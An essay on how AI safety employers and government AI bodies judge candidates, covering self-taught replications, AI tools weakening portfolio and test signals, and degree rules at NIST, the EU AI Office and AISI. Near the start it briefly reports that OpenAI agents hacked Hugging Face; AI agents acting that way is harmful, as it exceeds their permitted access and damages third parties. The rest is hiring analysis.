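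Redwood's later record counts against the strongest version of the criticism. According to Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, the organisation has published research with Anthropic and Britain's AISI, and in August 2026 its chief scientist joined two METR staff to investigate an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. An organisation can evidently become trusted without starting from a team of senior academics. But Redwood is only one organisation, its staff have since gained years of experience, and nobody can say whether a few more experienced researchers in 2023 would have saved it time.

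### People hired after teaching themselves

Rahtz's replication is unusual because an assessor has said how he judged it. Shah, who considered Rahtz for an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, said the write-up was easily enough for an interview and went most of the way towards an offer. He said it would also have earned an interview at DeepMind. His comments are strong support for one very thorough piece of work, from an expert who was willing to read it.

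Redwood, Anthropic and OpenAI's safety team had also hired self-taught machine-learning engineers by the early 2020s. The field was smaller then, AI tools could not yet write much of the code in a replication, and at least some of the employers were desperate for engineers.

These success stories are also a selected sample. People who spend four months on a replication and then hear nothing from employers have little reason to write about it, and others are unlikely to write about it either. Ten success stories could come from 12 attempts or from 1,000. Of 11 safety researchers interviewed in the same period, three had dropped out of PhDs, and almost all the others had finished one or were doing one. The interviewer did not choose them at random either, but doctorates were clearly common among researchers even while engineers were entering the field without them.

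An employer could give candidates better evidence than anecdotes by reporting how many applicants submitted a replication in a year, how many of those it interviewed, and how many it hired. Comparing these applicants with others who had similar experience but no replication would be a rough test of whether the work improved their chances.

### Who can afford to work for free

Public work takes time that many capable people don't have. *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings* describes a program that plays a strategy game, a personal project that took much of two years and thousands of experimental runs. Few employers expect that much, but even a modest project can be expensive. Suppose a training run takes eight hours on a rented processor costing $2 an hour. Testing ten versions of a program five times each would cost $800, not counting the candidate's time.

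Differences in what a replication costs candidates can weaken the signal as well as being unfair. Suppose a replication improves a candidate's prospects by an amount worth $10,000 to them. In time and computing, it costs $4,000 for an able candidate with savings and $8,000 for a weaker candidate with savings, who needs longer. It costs $15,000 for an able candidate who would have to give up paid work. Both candidates with savings do the replication and the third doesn't. An employer that checks only whether candidates have done a replication is then selecting for savings.

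An assessor who can read the code judges the candidates better, because the weaker candidate's replication will probably look worse. But this doesn't help the able candidate without savings, who has no work for the assessor to read.

The objection is therefore much stronger against requiring public work than against accepting it. A replication done over a few months of evenings may be an easier way in for someone who could never spend five years on a PhD. Some useful projects also need little computing power. Apollo Research suggests that candidates prepare by using Inspect, a free software framework, to build tests for language models, which doesn't involve training a model.

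Employers can reduce the disadvantage by treating a missing portfolio as missing information instead of a bad sign, and by offering promising people without one a paid task, which has to be short so that people with jobs can fit it in. FAR.AI pays for its trial of up to a week, but someone with a full-time job may have to use a quarter of their annual holiday to do it. FAR.AI says it may be able to find other ways of testing people who can't do the trial.

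## What AI tools do to the value of written and coded evidence

Employers spend money and staff time on paid trials such as FAR.AI's. They used to be able to get some of the same information by reading a portfolio, because weak candidates found good code and clear prose hard to produce. Spence showed that a signal separates people only if the less able find it harder to produce. AI tools that write code and prose can shrink or remove that difference.

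### When the cost difference disappears

Suppose any candidate would work up to 200 hours to get an interview. A replication takes an able candidate 100 hours and a weaker one 300. Only the able candidate will do one, so the employer can safely interview anyone who has a replication to show.

Suppose AI cuts everyone's time by nine-tenths, so that a replication takes one candidate 10 hours instead of 100 and the other 30 instead of 300. Both now do one, so the employer can't use it to tell them apart. The employer could ask instead for a project ten times as ambitious, which would again take them 100 and 300 hours.

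But if the AI does nearly all the work, both candidates may need 10 hours per replication. Both will then do up to 20 replications but no more, so an employer can't tell them apart by requiring a certain number.

The real situation is probably somewhere in between. If a replication takes the able candidate 10 hours and the weaker one 12, the employer has to ask for 17 of them to put the weaker candidate off. Those 17 cost the able candidate 170 hours, for an interview worth 200. In general, the able candidate has to spend at least this share of what the interview is worth:

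share spent = able candidate's time / weaker candidate's time

The share was a third before AI and is now five-sixths. The signal therefore becomes very wasteful some time before it stops working.

AI tools also make it harder to tell candidates apart by reading their code. The tools can tidy the code, write the tests and write commit messages that give a sensible reason for every change.

### What happened on Freelancer.com

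The best evidence on how employers react comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers post short jobs and freelancers bid for them with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the site's coding jobs in *Making Talk Cheap*. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the freelancer had spent on each proposal.

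Before language models came into wide use, making a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a freelancer's chances as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Better-tailored proposals generally took more effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort. These findings come from records of real bids and jobs.

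The records don't measure each freelancer's ability, so Galdin and Silbert built a model to estimate who would lose out. They assumed, as Spence did, that abler people find effort easier, and they inferred each person's ability from their effort and their bid. They fitted the model to data from before language models, then simulated the same market with no written signals. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Abler freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they did worse when everyone had to compete on price.

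*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) examines what employers did on Freelancer.com. On 19 April 2023, the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter for a specific job. Employers couldn't see who had the button or who had used it. The data cover 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months. Cui and colleagues measured how closely each letter was tailored to the job post by the overlap in their important words.

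Nearly two-thirds of the people with access tried the tool, and it helped write about 17% of letters. Using it raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. The gains were largest for people who had previously written generic letters, so tailoring became a less useful way to tell bidders apart. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from an employer to a bidder) fell by 52%, and the drop was larger among experienced employers. The correlation between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarises a freelancer's past jobs and reviews, rose by 22%.

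| Outcome | Simulated: no written signals (Galdin and Silbert) | Observed: after the tool arrived (Cui and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the written application | None, by assumption | Link with callbacks down 52% |
| Role of reputation | One of the few things employers can still see | Link with callbacks up 22% |
| Ability of those hired | Top fifth hired 19% less, bottom fifth 14% more | Not measured |
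| Wages | Down 5% | No evidence of change |
| Jobs filled | Down 1.5% | No evidence of change |

The last two rows are compatible, because the real letters lost only part of their value and the observed period was short. But nobody has yet observed the loss of able workers that the simulation predicts.

It isn't clear that employers were right to turn to reputation. In Galdin and Silbert's model, reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. This figure may understate their usefulness, since the model infers ability partly from the effort people put into proposals, and a work history may show other things. Cui and colleagues note that the shift may favour established workers over newcomers, who have no work history.

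Neither study predicts what will happen in AI safety. Both used the same site, and the second built on the first, so they are not independent. In the simulation, employers came out slightly ahead because freelancers' lower pay made up for the drop in their quality. A research organisation that pays fixed salaries and is short of supervisors would not get that saving.

The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened for letters written without the site's tool, and this result does seem likely to carry over. Some of those writers may have used another AI model, but an employer who can't tell who used AI has to discount everyone's work. A candidate who wrote every line of a replication by hand will get little credit for it unless they can prove they did.

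### Anthropic's take-home test

Employers that distrust portfolios can set their own tests, but AI tools can do those too. The best-documented case is Anthropic, which in late 2023 had more promising applicants than it could interview for performance engineering, the work of making AI models run faster on specialised chips. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes the test he wrote in response and how Anthropic's successive Claude models caught up with it.

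Candidates had four hours to speed up a program running on an imaginary chip that Hume had simulated. They were scored on how few clock cycles the program took. They could use AI tools, as they could on the job. Over 1,000 people have taken the test, and dozens now work at Anthropic. One early candidate scored far above the rest, and soon after starting he found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, with little on their résumés to recommend them.

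By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every candidate within the four-hour limit. Hume used that model to find where it began to struggle and started the second version of the test there. He also cut the time to two hours, mainly because four-hour slots were hard to schedule, and put more weight on clever ideas than on debugging or writing a lot of code.

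The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped because it thought that the chip's memory allowed nothing faster. Most human candidates reach the same conclusion. When Hume told it what score was possible, it found the trick it had missed, and by the two-hour mark it had matched the best human result. Anthropic has since published the test, with these scores:

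| Model and time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session (about equal to the best human in two hours) | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in Anthropic's test system | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, many more than two hours | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved system | 1,363 |

The best human entry with no time limit was still well ahead of any model's when Hume wrote in January 2026. But few applicants can spend unlimited time on a test.

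Some of Hume's colleagues wanted to ban AI from the two-hour test. He thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and that people who are useful alongside AI at work should be able to show it in a test. Others wanted to pass only candidates who did much better than Claude alone. Hume objected that candidates spend about half the time just understanding the problem. Claude is far ahead by then, so their best strategy might be to sit back and watch it work.

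He first tried a new problem based on one of the hardest optimisations he had done at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 found an approach he hadn't thought of. He changed the problem to rule out that approach, but the model still solved it when he gave it longer to think. Engineers on many platforms have struggled with similar problems, so the model had probably learned from many examples.

In Hume's much stranger replacement test, candidates solve puzzles in a tiny, severely restricted programming language, using as few instructions as they can. Hume provides no debugging tools, so candidates must decide whether to build some or have an AI model build them. The test measures how well candidates reason about an unfamiliar problem and judge when a tool is worth the time. Hume regrets that it looks much less like the job than the test it replaced.

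Hume reports that early scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, and that one of his most capable colleagues beat every candidate. This is encouraging, but he gives no figures, and past work isn't the same as later performance at Anthropic. If the scores only confirmed what a strong record already showed, the test would add little for people who have one. It is mostly useful for finding strong candidates without a record, as the original did, and it's too early to say whether the puzzles do that. Work tests are also useful partly because they resemble the job. A puzzle that AI can't solve may resemble it less, and so may predict performance less well than the old test once did. Models have improved a great deal since January, and Hume wondered how long the new version would last.

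### Skill in directing AI

Work produced with AI can still be good evidence of a candidate's ability. If engineers now spend their days directing AI, a candidate who produces excellent work with it has shown the skill the employer needs, and a test that forbids AI measures outdated skills.

Elicit, which makes AI tools for research, wants candidates to use AI in its deeper technical interviews, on their own machines and with their own tools. Its *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* explains that the company's engineers spend most of the day steering teams of AI agents. Elicit still bars AI from conversations about values, product sense and past system designs, and from some simple coding tasks.

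One strong candidate at Elicit spent the first ten minutes reading the specification and planning with an agent. They noted which requirements to leave until later, spotted a gap in the specification that most candidates missed, and had another agent criticise the plan. They didn't finish everything, but they could explain each choice. Weak candidates let the model write code at once and accepted whatever it produced. Their programs sometimes more or less worked, so Elicit had to watch candidates work to see the difference.

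An employer that could get the same replication by asking an AI model has no reason to hire someone for doing so. The employer needs to know what the candidate added, such as choosing the question, noticing a wrong result or rejecting a bad suggestion. Portfolios don't show this because they contain only the finished program. A candidate can make some of it visible by publishing the plan, the rejected approaches and the errors they caught in the model's work, though an AI model could invent that record too.

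Elicit also had a take-home task that Claude Opus 4.5 mostly solved on its first attempt. It concluded that keeping problems just beyond the reach of current models would mean constantly reworking them, and that interviews should test prioritisation, taste and communication instead. That sounds sensible, but these qualities are harder to mark consistently than clock cycles, and Elicit has published no evidence that its interviews predict performance. If models get better at planning and checking their own work, steering them well may also become easy for everyone and stop separating candidates, as happened with tailored letters.

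Anthropic says in *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) that it wants people who "excel at collaborating with AI". It lets applicants use Claude to polish a résumé they have drafted themselves, but forbids AI in live interviews and take-home tests unless it says otherwise. The ban is easier to enforce in a live interview than on a take-home test.

### More papers than anyone can read

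Research papers have the same problem on a larger scale. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that reviewers used to treat a polished manuscript as proof of months of effort, and clear prose as a sign of clear thought. Because AI tools now let anyone produce both with no effort, the paper proposes that reviewers judge a 1,500-word brief and leave models to check the experimental record.

The preprint server arXiv, where most AI researchers post their papers, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that there used to be an obvious practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators only had to deal with people who far exceeded it. On 1 October 2026, arXiv introduced a stopgap limit of two submissions a month and three under consideration at once, with rejected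 papers counting towards the total (Avasthi, 2026). The limit applies to whoever submits the paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large teams to get round it by taking turns.

Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. She points out that people who work quickly with AI still choose the questions and judge the results. The cap changes little for employers. It protects moderators from too many submissions, but someone could still post 24 papers a year without understanding any of them, so a long publication list is weaker evidence than it used to be.

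STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to test authors' understanding directly. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, reports that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at the major theory conferences. A correct and important result may therefore reveal little about its author, which is a more serious problem than a glut of bad papers.

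For 2027, STOC limits each author to five papers, publishes all submissions with their authors' names, and requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a visible human author to explain the main ideas, the difficulties and how the paper overcomes them. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Despite these rules, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years and above the 1,200 to 1,600 it expected. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference closer to AI safety, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

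Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) supports the video because it adds some effort and checks that at least one author understands the paper. The post also raises the concern that the video will hurt people who aren't native speakers of English. A video by one author also gives an employer no evidence about the paper's other authors.

STOC also asks authors to disclose how they used AI, though its *Call for Papers* exempts minor copy-editing. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, understands that an admission won't count against a paper, which gives authors no reason to lie, but then wonders what the disclosure is for. But Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects that once hiring committees use disclosures to judge people, authors will word them carefully or even misleadingly.

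Fortnow recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty, which advise hiring committees to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. The guidelines also advise committees to test how well candidates understand those works, for example by asking them to explain the mathematics at a blackboard. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, says many European institutions already judge people on three papers, as did every hiring committee she has served on. Limiting the number of papers considered removes the reward for producing more than anyone can read, but it works only if somebody reads the ones submitted. Fortnow asked candidates for a single paper as a department chair, and isn't sure that someone always read it.

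### Evidence that is still hard to produce

Having candidates explain their work live still gives fairly good evidence, because they have to answer questions they couldn't prepare for. This is safer in person, since Elicit has met candidates who used AI to answer screening questions in real time or to change their appearance on video. But an explanation is better evidence of understanding than of the ability to do the work, since someone could study an AI-written replication for a week and then discuss it well. An interviewer can go further by changing an assumption, asking the candidate to predict the new result, and then running the experiment with them.

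Old work has gained a little value as evidence. Nobody will suspect that a model wrote Rahtz's 2018 replication, and the theory faculty put no limit on papers from before July 2026. This helps only people who were already working then, a group that will slowly shrink as a share of applicants. The date also has to come from a reliable source, such as a preprint server, because programmers can set any date in their own commit histories.

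The value of outside review depends on how carefully the reviewer reads the work. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging a three-day AI safety research contest with 234 entries. The organisers expected judges to spend 20 to 30 minutes on each report, including written feedback. He judged eight and found, using a script he had written to check his marking, that his standard had slipped by three-quarters of a level. A good result in such a contest is a reason to read the entry, but it can't replace reading it. Conference acceptance may become a weaker signal for the same reason as submissions grow.

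Months of work alongside someone who can judge its quality are probably the hardest evidence to fake. That colleague sees how a candidate reacts when the model gives a wrong answer that sounds confident, which no finished project shows. The employer should talk to the colleague rather than rely on a letter. Fortnow complains that AI now seems to write many recommendation letters, and a commenter on his post would assume that a referee who sends an AI-written letter doesn't think much of the candidate.

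### Whether credentials gain

Credentials can gain influence without becoming any more accurate. Suppose an employer combines a work test with a validity of 0.33 and a degree with a validity of 0.10, roughly the figures from research on ordinary jobs. If the two make unrelated errors, the best weight for each is proportional to

r / (1 − r²)

where r is its validity. The work test should count about 3.7 times as much as the degree. If AI halves the test's validity, it should count only about 1.7 times as much. The degree now matters more to the decision, but the combined validity has fallen from 0.34 to 0.19, so the employer is choosing worse than before.

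That adjustment is reasonable, but ignoring the work altogether would be an overreaction, because even with AI it is still a better guide than credentials. AI can also weaken credentials, since students can use it for coursework and theses, and applicants can use it to get into selective programmes. With a doctorate, at least, the employer can still ask the supervisor about the candidate.

People who relied mainly on public work to enter the field are the most likely to lose out. A self-taught engineer with an excellent replication now needs someone to spend an hour questioning them about it, and may not get that hour without a familiar name on their résumé. A research team can offer the hour if it interviews a few strangers in each round. An employer with nobody qualified to ask the questions can't, but it can still check a degree quickly.

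## Degree requirements and hiring rules in government AI bodies

Government recruiters ask for degrees partly because they often have no colleague who could question a candidate about code. Public hiring also follows set procedures, and a degree fits these procedures much better than a replication of published research does.

### Why a degree suits public procedure

A government department usually has to fit a job into a category that law or regulation already defines, whereas a company can create a job for whoever impresses its engineers. In the US civil service, each office job belongs to an occupational series, such as 2210 for IT management or 1550 for computer science. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets minimum qualifications for each series. Agencies have some freedom to accept other evidence, but they can't waive a legal requirement, even for an exceptional applicant.

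Human resources staff often screen applicants first. At the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US government's AI testing centre, they decide who is eligible before the hiring manager gets the applications. They don't need technical training to compare a university transcript with a list of required courses.

Rejected applicants can also object. NIST lets people ask it to reconsider a decision about their qualifications. People who apply to AISI can complain to its parent department and then to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment in Britain. Officials therefore need reasons that will satisfy someone who took no part in the decision. In the questions and answers in its *Competency-Based Qualification Standard*, OPM tells agencies to keep a written analysis of what each job involves, partly to support "defensible hiring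 decisions". A missing degree is easy to defend as a reason for rejection, but an engineer who finds a candidate's code derivative may need a second engineer to agree.

These procedures limit favouritism, but they also make some of the evidence that AI safety employers value most look suspect. For example, a rejected applicant may see a calibrated reference as a favour to a friend.

In the US, OPM's *Competency-Based Qualification Standard for the Information Technology Management Series, 2210* lets an agency make an exception for someone who misses a stated requirement but has exceptional experience. At least two people with professional standing in the field have to verify that experience. Rejecting the applicant is less work, so a busy personnel officer has little reason to use the exception.

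### How American grades reward degrees

Most federal agencies rank their posts on the General Schedule, from GS-1 to GS-15, and pay rises with the grade. According to 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees*, a bachelor's degree can qualify someone for GS-5, a master's or law degree for GS-9, and a doctorate for GS-11. Equivalent work experience can replace the degree at each level. In job-board copies of two NIST postings, *AI Standards Architect* (2026) and *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026), base pay starts at $51,332 for GS-9 and $74,441 for GS-12, before supplements for location.

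Two people who could do the same work may start at different salaries because one has a degree and the other can't show equivalent experience. In *Merit Matters*, OPM director Kupor (2026) accepts that the government generally pays less than private employers, but argues that rules about degrees and length of service make the problem worse by placing skilled people in grades that are too low for them.

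80,000 Hours used a federal workforce database to calculate what share of employees at each grade held degrees:

| Grade | Undergraduate degree only | Master's or equivalent | Doctorate or equivalent | Any graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-9 | 30.2% | 13.3% | 0.5% | 13.8% |
| GS-11 | 34.3% | 19.9% | 1.4% | 21.3% |
| GS-12 | 35.8% | 22.6% | 3.7% | 26.3% |
| GS-13 | 39.5% | 26.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% |
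| GS-14 | 40.4% | 31.1% | 9.7% | 40.8% |
| GS-15 | 42.5% | 31.7% | 14.2% | 45.9% |

Graduate degrees are more than three times as common at GS-15 as at GS-9, yet more than half of GS-15 staff don't have one. A master's degree is the usual educational route into GS-9, but only about 14% of staff at that grade have any graduate degree, and 56% apparently have no degree at all. Most GS-9 staff must therefore have qualified under the rule that lets experience substitute for education.

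The figures are undated and cover every kind of federal work, so they are weak evidence about AI posts. They also can't establish that degrees cause promotion, because many agencies pay for staff to take a master's and some senior people earned theirs after they had started being promoted.

### The 2026 standard for IT posts

In April 2026, OPM published new rules for series 2210, which covers most of the government's IT specialists and some of its AI researchers. A 2020 executive order had directed agencies to rely less on educational credentials, and Axios' *Federal government ditched degree requirements in IT hiring* (2024) reported a White House plan to move the whole series to skills-based hiring.

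OPM's earlier standard already let people qualify through either education or experience, so headlines about the end of degree requirements exaggerate what changed. An experienced programmer could qualify without a degree, and some applicants could meet the minimum with a degree alone.

Kupor writes that under the new standard, a formal assessment, rather than a degree or minimum years of experience, will decide whether someone is fit for a 2210 job. Applicants for programming jobs used to tick a box claiming to be experts in Perl, but under his plan they take a coding test. He thinks the sheepskin effect, the extra pay for finishing a degree, exists mainly because hiring is hard and employers are lazy, so they let universities do the selecting.

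OPM's own questions and answers describe a less radical policy, in which applicants must show a minimum level in each required skill "in addition to" meeting any requirement for specialised experience. Education may serve as a proxy for that experience. The standard states that people normally gain the necessary knowledge through a year's work at the next grade down, "but may now" gain it by other means. It also bars agencies from requiring education or accepting it as a substitute for showing the skills.

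These statements are hard to reconcile completely. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM cuts degree requirements for government tech jobs in new standards* (2026) gives another version, in which an unnamed official calls education one of several ways to show competency. Most likely, applicants must pass both a skills assessment and a separate experience check, and a degree can help only with the experience check.

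If so, a master's in computer science no longer qualifies a graduate on its own. A self-taught programmer can now prove their skill in a test, but must still persuade the agency that they have the equivalent of a year's relevant work. Kupor is therefore right that nobody needs a degree for these posts, but experience still matters more than he suggests.

Much also depends on what the agency tests. OPM scores each skill from 1, basic awareness, to 5, recognised expertise. At GS-9, it requires level 3 in attention to detail, customer service, interpersonal skills and teamwork, and level 2 in reasoning. Higher grades add technical competence, but each agency has to decide which technical skills the job needs and how to test them. An agency with good engineers could set a demanding exercise in testing AI models, while one without them might buy a general test that barely measures candidates'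 machine learning skills.

OPM is rewriting all 604 federal job series and told Congress that it planned to finish by the end of fiscal year 2027. In its answers on the IT standard, it still says the computer science series (1550) requires minimum college coursework. A single agency can therefore advertise one AI job that requires a degree and another that doesn't.

### How the US testing centre hires

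The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is the part of NIST that tests leading AI models, with the companies' voluntary cooperation. The government has recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its adverts from before the April reform used at least three occupational series, with very different rules on education:

| CAISI post | Series | Education | Experience |
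|---|---|---|---|
| Member of technical staff | IT management, 2210 | Doesn't count towards qualifying | One year at GS-12 or GS-14 level, depending on the post's level |
| AI standards architect | Computer science, 1550 | Bachelor's in computer science, or any bachelor's with 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computing | One year at GS-9 or GS-12 level; doctoral study can replace it at the lower level |
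| Partnerships manager | Social science, 0101 | Related degree, or four years' experience, or a mix of the two | One year at GS-14 level |

CAISI has used the IT series for much of its research hiring, which lets it consider people without a computer science degree. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* gives the official title of an AI research scientist as "IT Specialist (AI)", with pay of up to $195,200. NIST also asked for IT-related experience when CAISI wanted someone to evaluate biological AI models for national security risks.

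NIST advertised these posts under direct-hire authority, which agencies can use for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates. For the technical staff post, NIST sends every applicant who meets the minimum requirements to the hiring manager, without scoring or ranking them first. This should help someone with an unusual background, because the person choosing among the eligible applicants is closer to the work.

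But applicants still have to pass the first check, which screens for work experience the way employers elsewhere screen for a degree. NIST reads only two pages of a résumé. To get credit for any experience, applicants should list the months and hours they worked. Unpaid work counts, including volunteering for professional, student and community organisations. A replication done alone at home is harder to present in this form. The advert asks for a year of work equivalent to a GS-12 post, including contributions to technical projects in a team. A solo project can't show that teamwork, however good the code is.

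The rules for computer scientists are stricter in that candidates for the standards architect post must have a bachelor's degree, but looser in that three years of doctoral study count the same as a completed doctorate at the lower of the two levels. Someone who leaves a PhD near the end therefore loses nothing at that level, though many private employers might treat them worse.

Another part of NIST advertised a single job coordinating its work on AI standards and opened it to two occupational series, computer scientists and social scientists. Both would do the same work and need the same specialised experience, such as research on machine-learning tools and contributions to technical guidelines. A computer scientist must also have a degree with the required coursework and send a transcript, while a social scientist can substitute four years' experience that gave them knowledge equivalent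 to a degree.

An applicant without a degree who has spent ten years studying how people use AI systems can qualify, but one who has spent ten years building them cannot qualify for the same job. The coursework rule evidently comes from the occupational series rather than the duties.

The adverts can also seem contradictory. For the partnerships manager post, NIST lists a degree as one way to meet the basic requirements, then states under "Education" that applicants can't use education to qualify. The second statement probably means that a degree can't replace the required year of senior experience. An applicant with the right degree might still conclude that it was worthless, or give up on applying.

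### The European AI Office, profile by profile

The AI Office belongs to the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from AI companies, order them to fix problems and fine them. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 contract posts in 2027, if the budget allows. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years.

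Everyone must be an EU citizen, know two official EU languages, provide character references and eventually pass a computer-based multiple-choice test. The educational rules depend on the profile and on the post's "function group", a broad level of responsibility. The highest group for contract staff is IV, and European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a notice for a legal officer, explains that this group requires at least three years of completed university study. Combining the two documents gives these requirements:

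| Profile | Education | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Technology specialist (group IV) | At least three years of university, no subject named | No minimum stated |
| Legal officer (group IV) | Law degree | Two years with a master's, three with a bachelor's |
| Operations specialist (group IV) | At least three years of university, no subject named | No minimum stated |
| Paralegal (group III) | Post-secondary diploma in a relevant field | Two years, which may come before the diploma |

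The technology specialist profile is closest to AI safety research. It lists ten specialisms, including model evaluation, interpretability, security and forecasting, and invites people with other mixes of skills to apply. The Commission wants to know what applicants can do. They need a degree, but because it can be in any subject, it indicates almost nothing about their technical skill. A philosophy graduate who has learned to test language models can apply, even though a better engineer who never went to university cannot.

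The degree requirement for legal officers is much more closely related to the job. They must have studied law and worked in EU digital, competition or product safety law, with some hands-on experience of compliance checks or investigations. They also need to know the legal problems that AI raises. A master's degree reduces the required experience by one year. These requirements seem reasonable because legal officers may have to defend a fine against a large company's lawyers.

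The operations profile describes people who can track several enforcement cases, prepare briefings and improve office procedures. As with the technologists, any three-year degree meets the requirement. The degree's value is less clear here, because a good record of running complicated projects is better evidence of the same ability. Paralegals need only a diploma, but it must be in a relevant field such as document management or public administration.

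EU law is a little more flexible than these notices suggest. Article 82 of the Conditions of Employment of Other Servants, the regulation on contract staff, sets the three-year rule for group IV, but it also allows an institution to accept professional training of an equivalent level if it can justify this in the interest of the service. The legal officer notice lists only the diploma, so a self-taught engineer who read it would have no reason to think an exception was possible. A recruiter who wanted to hire them would have to make a special case, and the exception may not cover someone who learned entirely on their own, because the clause refers to training.

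The Commission also requires that a member state's authorities have issued a candidate's qualifications or recognised them as equivalent. An EU citizen with a degree from an American university may therefore need extra paperwork, even if the office's specialists know the university well.

The AI Act sets different criteria for its scientific panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office and can warn it about risks from general-purpose models. Article 68 requires scientific or technical expertise in AI, independence from AI companies, and the ability to work carefully and objectively. It doesn't mention a degree, though it leaves the Commission to organise the selection. Panel members are advisers, not staff, so the staff regulation's minimums don't apply to them. In principle, someone without a degree could advise the office on a model's dangers but not join its evaluation team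 by the ordinary route.

### Britain's exceptions from open competition

British civil service jobs normally go to the best candidate after a fair and open competition. In 2024, AISI told the Civil Service Commission that this process didn't suit the people it wanted to hire. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that leading AI specialists were used to starting work about a week after applying.

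Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. To justify exemption, AISI's parent department mainly argued that the institute had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills it needed.

The Commission usually treats exceptions as rare, and asking for one each time would have slowed AISI down, so the two organisations tried "class approvals". The Commission approved a small number of appointments in advance, on conditions about the type of role and how AISI chose people. Candidates had to go through technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported on how it used the approvals, the Commission checked that it had met the conditions, and the department then got a larger allowance. The Commission has since offered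 the same arrangement to other organisations. It publishes the more senior exceptions.

This arrangement lets AISI defend a hiring decision without relying on a credential, because it can point to several interviews and to conditions that a regulator set beforehand. The arrangement works only because AISI has people who can run a technical interview. The institute had about 90 technical staff by August 2025. A department with none would have to borrow interviewers or go back to checking certificates.

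The Commission is describing its own success, and it gives no figures on how many people AISI hired this way or how well they did. Exceptions to open competition may also favour insiders, because an employer that doesn't have to advertise a job will tend to approach people it already knows. An unknown candidate with excellent work may never hear about the job. Open competition is slower but gives that person a chance to apply.

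AISI also hires through open competition, yet its advert for a research scientist lists no educational requirement. AISI wants a strong background in machine learning or a related field and evidence of excellent research, which can be peer-reviewed papers, technical reports "or equivalent outputs". Open-source research code and reproducible results are an advantage. Civil service rules require the advert to list every criterion for the interview, so applicants know in advance what the assessors may consider.

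AISI's talent team compares each application with the essential criteria. A recruiter can easily recognise a paper, but needs more knowledge to judge whether a long blog post or a replication is an "equivalent output". The wording lets AISI accept such work, but whether it does depends on who reads the application and whether they ask a researcher for help.

### Whether dropping degree rules changes who gets hired

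Dropping a degree requirement from a job advert doesn't always change who gets hired. In 2024, researchers at Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute, which analyses job-market data, studied American employers that had dropped the requirement for some jobs. The share of hires without a bachelor's degree in those jobs rose by only about 3.5 percentage points. Because employers had kept the requirement for most jobs that had one, the change affected fewer than one in 700 hires across the country in 2023. About 45% of the firms changed their adverts without meaningfully changing whom they hired.

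Over a third of the firms hired noticeably more people without degrees, a change that is not visible in the average. The policy can therefore work when managers act on it. Staff have no reason to choose differently if a firm removes the degree requirement from its adverts but keeps the same recruiters, screening habits and interviews.

OPM's *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Consolidated Report to Congress* (2025) covers the year to September 2025, five years after the first executive order on skills-based hiring. In about 91% of job announcements open to the public, which produced 92.5% of the selections, agencies relied only on questionnaires in which applicants rated themselves. An applicant who honestly rated their programming as intermediate would lose to a weaker programmer who chose "expert".

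OPM surveyed 117 agencies, and 68% said they used more than one assessment method. This is compatible with the other figure, because an agency can answer yes after using a proper test for a handful of jobs. Only 15% of agencies carrying out the reforms had psychologists who specialise in designing such tests, and OPM concluded that agencies lacked the expertise to develop technical assessments they could defend.

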